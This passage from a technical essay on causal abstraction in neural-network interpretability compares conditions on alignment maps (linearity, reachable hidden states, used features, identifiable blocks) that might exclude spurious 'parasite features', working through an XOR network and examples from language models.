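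Geiger and colleagues respond by keeping a permissive definition of implementation but denying that every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training. They imagine a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes shows the same relation as a pair of faces. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness did so only for a limited range of objects.

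For such predictions, it matters how the system implements the algorithm, because a new input has to set the right internal variables without help from the researcher. Geiger and colleagues expect this to happen if the variables are "native" to the way the system works, but think it unlikely if the variables are foreign to it.

This explains why the choice of map matters, but it gives researchers no way to recognise a native variable before they see the new inputs. It is therefore still worth looking for conditions on $\varphi$.

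### Comparing conditions on a small network

The XOR network is small enough that we can compare several conditions exactly. Its output layer reads only $a$, which holds the finished answer, and ignores $m$, which holds $2x_1 + x_2$. There are 4,096 possible tables of outputs after exchanges. The counts below come from working through the example by hand, not from a published experiment.

| Condition on the map | Tables that some map fits | Node stores $x_1$ | Node stores $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | Node stores the answer |
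|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4,096 | fits | fits | fits |
| invertible and linear | 28 | does not fit | fits | fits |
| exchanges lead only to hidden states that inputs produce | 4 | fits | does not fit | fits |
| exchanges replace whole neurons | 2 | does not fit | does not fit | fits |

Of the three algorithms, only the one that stores the answer describes what the output layer uses. Each of the middle two conditions rejects one of the wrong algorithms and accepts the other.

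### Limited complexity

The most common condition is to keep the map simple, usually by allowing only rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers may have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues partially justify linear maps on the grounds that later parts of the system can probably read linearly decodable information easily. They knew of no pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, but some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences did so, using the direction of a vector to store a symbol and its magnitude to store the symbol's position.

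Limiting the size of the map excludes most tables. A yes-or-no task with $n$ inputs has $n^2 - n$ free entries, so there are $2^{n^2-n}$ possible tables. Maps that take $b$ bits to store can together fit at most $2^b$ of them. With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 free entries, so maps that take far fewer than 999,000 bits to store can fit only a tiny fraction of the tables.

But the algorithms researchers propose are short. A map could decode the input from the hidden state, run the algorithm, and pick a hidden state that gives the required output, all without storing a table. Its size would depend mainly on the network and the algorithm, not on the number of inputs. A size limit could therefore exclude almost every table and still admit most algorithms that anyone would propose. This may be how the RevNets fitted both candidate algorithms to networks that had learned only one of them.

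Geiger and colleagues stress how difficult it was in practice to find the maps that Theorem 1 guarantees exist. They had difficulty mainly with the "identity of first argument" algorithm, not the two based on equality.

Requiring linearity is stricter, but the XOR network shows that even a rotation can mislead. Two coefficients of a linear map, $p$ for differences in $a$ and $q$ for differences in $m$, determine how an exchange changes $a$. The outputs depend only on where the point $(p, q)$ lies relative to eight lines, which divide the plane into 28 regions. (This ignores maps that put $a$ exactly on the threshold.) One region contains a rotation by about 27 degrees, under which the inner node's latent variable is proportional to

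$$u = 2a - m.$$

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, $u$ is 0, 1, 0 and −3, so it separates 11 from the rest. An exchange changes $a$ to

$$a_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(u_{\text{source}} - u_{\text{base}}).$$

With base 10 and source 11, $a$ becomes $1 - \tfrac{6}{5} = -\tfrac{1}{5}$, so the network outputs 0. The algorithm that stores $x_1$ AND $x_2$ also outputs 0 under this exchange, and the two agree on the other fifteen exchanges. The rotation has created a small parasite feature with an IIA of 100%, even though the output layer ignores $m$ and nothing after this layer uses $x_1$ AND $x_2$.

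Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's hidden states. A complex probe may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise, measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and favouring probes with short descriptions, but never settled the debate.

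### Success on unseen inputs

Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalisation should be crucial to causal abstraction, because memorised patterns do not transfer to new data. The experiments with unseen words support this only partly, because they exposed the map for a random language model but not the parasite that linked topic to sentiment.

Such tests check whether the map predicts the results of new interventions, whereas Geiger and colleagues want the algorithm to predict what the system does when nobody intervenes. The map that linked gender to verb number worked to some extent on new sentences, but the made-up rule does not predict the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman".

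Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) as an example of the kind of prediction they have in mind. Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict whether models would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gives the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to an existing algorithm.

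For two-digit addition, a similar test could use the model's rare mistakes. If a located variable is the carry, the answer should tend to be off by 10 on problems where that variable has the wrong value. We would not expect this pattern from a parasite feature.

The choice of new inputs also matters. Suppose a network copies $x_1$ to its output, and a researcher tests it only on inputs with $x_1 = x_2$. An algorithm that copies $x_2$ instead will pass, however many such inputs the researcher tries. The input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake. No finite test set rules out every error of this kind, because a network can always behave differently on an input outside the set.

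### Hidden states the network normally visits

Another proposal is to reject interventions that push the network into unfamiliar states. *Parasite Features* describes work by Grant and colleagues (2025) on "divergent representations", in which an intervention activates directions that are inactive in the network's normal computation. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which uses directions that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" divergence, which activates representations outside the normal range. A ban on unfamiliar hidden states is looser than the verifiers' restriction to reachable states, because the altered hidden state must occur on some input, but not necessarily the base input.

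In the XOR network, this condition rules out all but four tables, in which the node stores $x_1$, $x_2$, the answer, or something that does not affect the output. Every exchange must lead to one of the four hidden states that inputs produce, so the codes of those states must form a complete grid, with the node's latent variable giving the row and the other latent variable giving the column. The grid can be two by two, a single row, or a single column. None of these works for a node that stores $x_1$ AND $x_2$. Such a node has to separate the input 11 from the other three, which two equal rows cannot do. With a single row, the node's latent variable never changes, and with a single column, an exchange copies the whole source, so neither gives the right outputs.

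The algorithm that stores $x_1$ still passes, although the output layer does not use $x_1$. The circuit in which nothing reads $D_1$ also passes. All four combinations of $D_1$ and $D_2$ occur on ordinary inputs, so every exchange produces a state that some ordinary input also produces.

Sutter and colleagues note that parasite features can go undetected in the same way, because the direction that controls the output may be active on other inputs. In their thought experiment with an inert gender neuron, swapping a value from "woman" into "man" can produce a state with feminine gender and plural number, which is the normal state for "women".

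The condition also rejects legitimate experiments. The obvious way to check that $a$ holds the answer in the XOR network is to replace $a$ and leave $m$ alone. With base 00 and source 01, this gives $a = 1$ and $m = 0$, a combination that no input produces. The divergence is harmless because the output layer ignores $m$, but a researcher has to know something about the network's mechanism to see that.

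Sometimes the algorithm itself requires an unfamiliar state. Two digits add up to at most 18, so a sum ending in 9 never involves a carry from the ones column. For 24 + 35 = 59, setting the carry to 1 should change the answer to 69. A network that stored the carry beside the last digit would have to enter a state that no addition problem produces.

### Features the network uses

The previous conditions do not exclude variables that the network encodes but does not use as the algorithm specifies. One could therefore add the condition that the network uses the variable as specified. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful, because the feature must also reflect the reasoning behind the model's output.

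Geiger and colleagues draw on a similar idea from Jacqueline Harding. On this account, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. In the circuit with the inert variable, $D_1$ carries information about the first pair, but the circuit does not use that information.

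A researcher can see this in a small circuit by following the arrows, but the usual test in a language model is to remove a feature and measure what the model loses. This test was inconclusive for the supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B.

The test can also make the opposite error. A model may need a gender direction for pronouns and a number direction for verbs. Removing either would then hurt performance, so a general performance test would count both as used, even though the model doesn't use gender to determine a verb's number.

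A better test would check whether the network itself carries information from one direction to the other. A researcher could change the component that separates the inputs, without changing the one that controls the output, and see how later layers respond. If the network uses the changed component, the output should change too. Changing only the inert gender neuron, for example, leaves the verb singular. But an alignment map can blend the two components into one latent variable, and separating them requires further analysis. To decide which features the network uses, the researcher needs some of the knowledge about the mechanism that the alignment map was meant to provide.

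Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also consider alignment with an algorithm necessary but not sufficient. They instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They create variants of each network by altering components that do not matter for the task. If the networks share an interpretation, the similarity of hidden states should not reveal which variant came from which network.

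Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Their method avoids aligning a network with an algorithm, but it also relies on a choice of permitted maps, because it measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's hidden states into the other's.

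### Identifiable blocks

A paper from October 2026 starts from identifiability theory, which studies when a learned representation must recover the factors that generated the data. Some methods provably recover groups of coordinates, called blocks, but leave the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside each one undetermined. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* asks which re-descriptions preserve every causal abstraction that assigns one block to each high-level variable. According to its theorem, they are exactly those of the form

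$$T = \sigma \circ D,$$

where $D$ applies a separate invertible function to each block and $\sigma$ reorders the coordinates. The assignment of blocks to high-level variables has to move with them.

Outside this class, an intervention that fixes a value can become a computation that depends on the current state. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two one-bit blocks, and re-describe them as $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or". Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$. The re-description of the circuit with the inert variable mixes $D_1$ and $D_2$ in almost the same way, so this condition would reject it if $D_1$ and $D_2$ were the known blocks.

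The restriction removes all the freedom that Theorem 1 exploits. Suppose a hidden state has two blocks, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and the alignment map applies $\varphi_1$ to one and $\varphi_2$ to the other. Exchanging the whole of the first block gives

$$h' = \big(\varphi_1^{-1}(\varphi_1(h_1^{\text{source}})),\; \varphi_2^{-1}(\varphi_2(h_2^{\text{base}}))\big) = \big(h_1^{\text{source}},\; h_2^{\text{base}}\big).$$

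The functions cancel, so they can't affect the result however non-linear they are, and the map has nothing to fit. In the XOR network, with each neuron as a block, exchanging $a$ gives the source's answer and exchanging $m$ changes nothing. Only two of the 4,096 tables remain, and both wrong algorithms fail. A parasite that joins gender to verb number would also fail if gender and verb number were in separate blocks.

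If one block contained both, an exchange would move them together, and the researcher could not tell which of them had changed the output. The condition can also be too strict, because the theorem concerns preserving every abstraction built on the blocks, and a map that mixes blocks may still preserve the one that matters. In the paper's four-bit example, the blocks are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$, and the high-level variables are $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_3 \oplus x_4$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2 \oplus x_3$ mixes the blocks, but $x_3$ cancels out of the first high-level variable, so the map preserves the abstraction.

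This condition is the most similar of those considered here to the verifiers' rules for auxiliary variables, because a researcher can check the form of a map without knowing what the network computes. But the theorem assumes that a block-aligned abstraction exists, and does not establish whether a particular network has one or where its blocks are. If a researcher may choose the blocks after applying an arbitrary $\varphi$, the test is vacuous again, because the latent variables in Theorem 1 would then qualify as blocks.

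The blocks must therefore come from outside the search for the algorithm. Identifiability results can supply them, but only under assumptions about the data or the form of the model. The paper's experiment used small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input, on synthetic data. Interventions transferred between independently trained autoencoders with approximately the intended effects. Finding such blocks in a language model without using the proposed algorithm to choose them is much harder.
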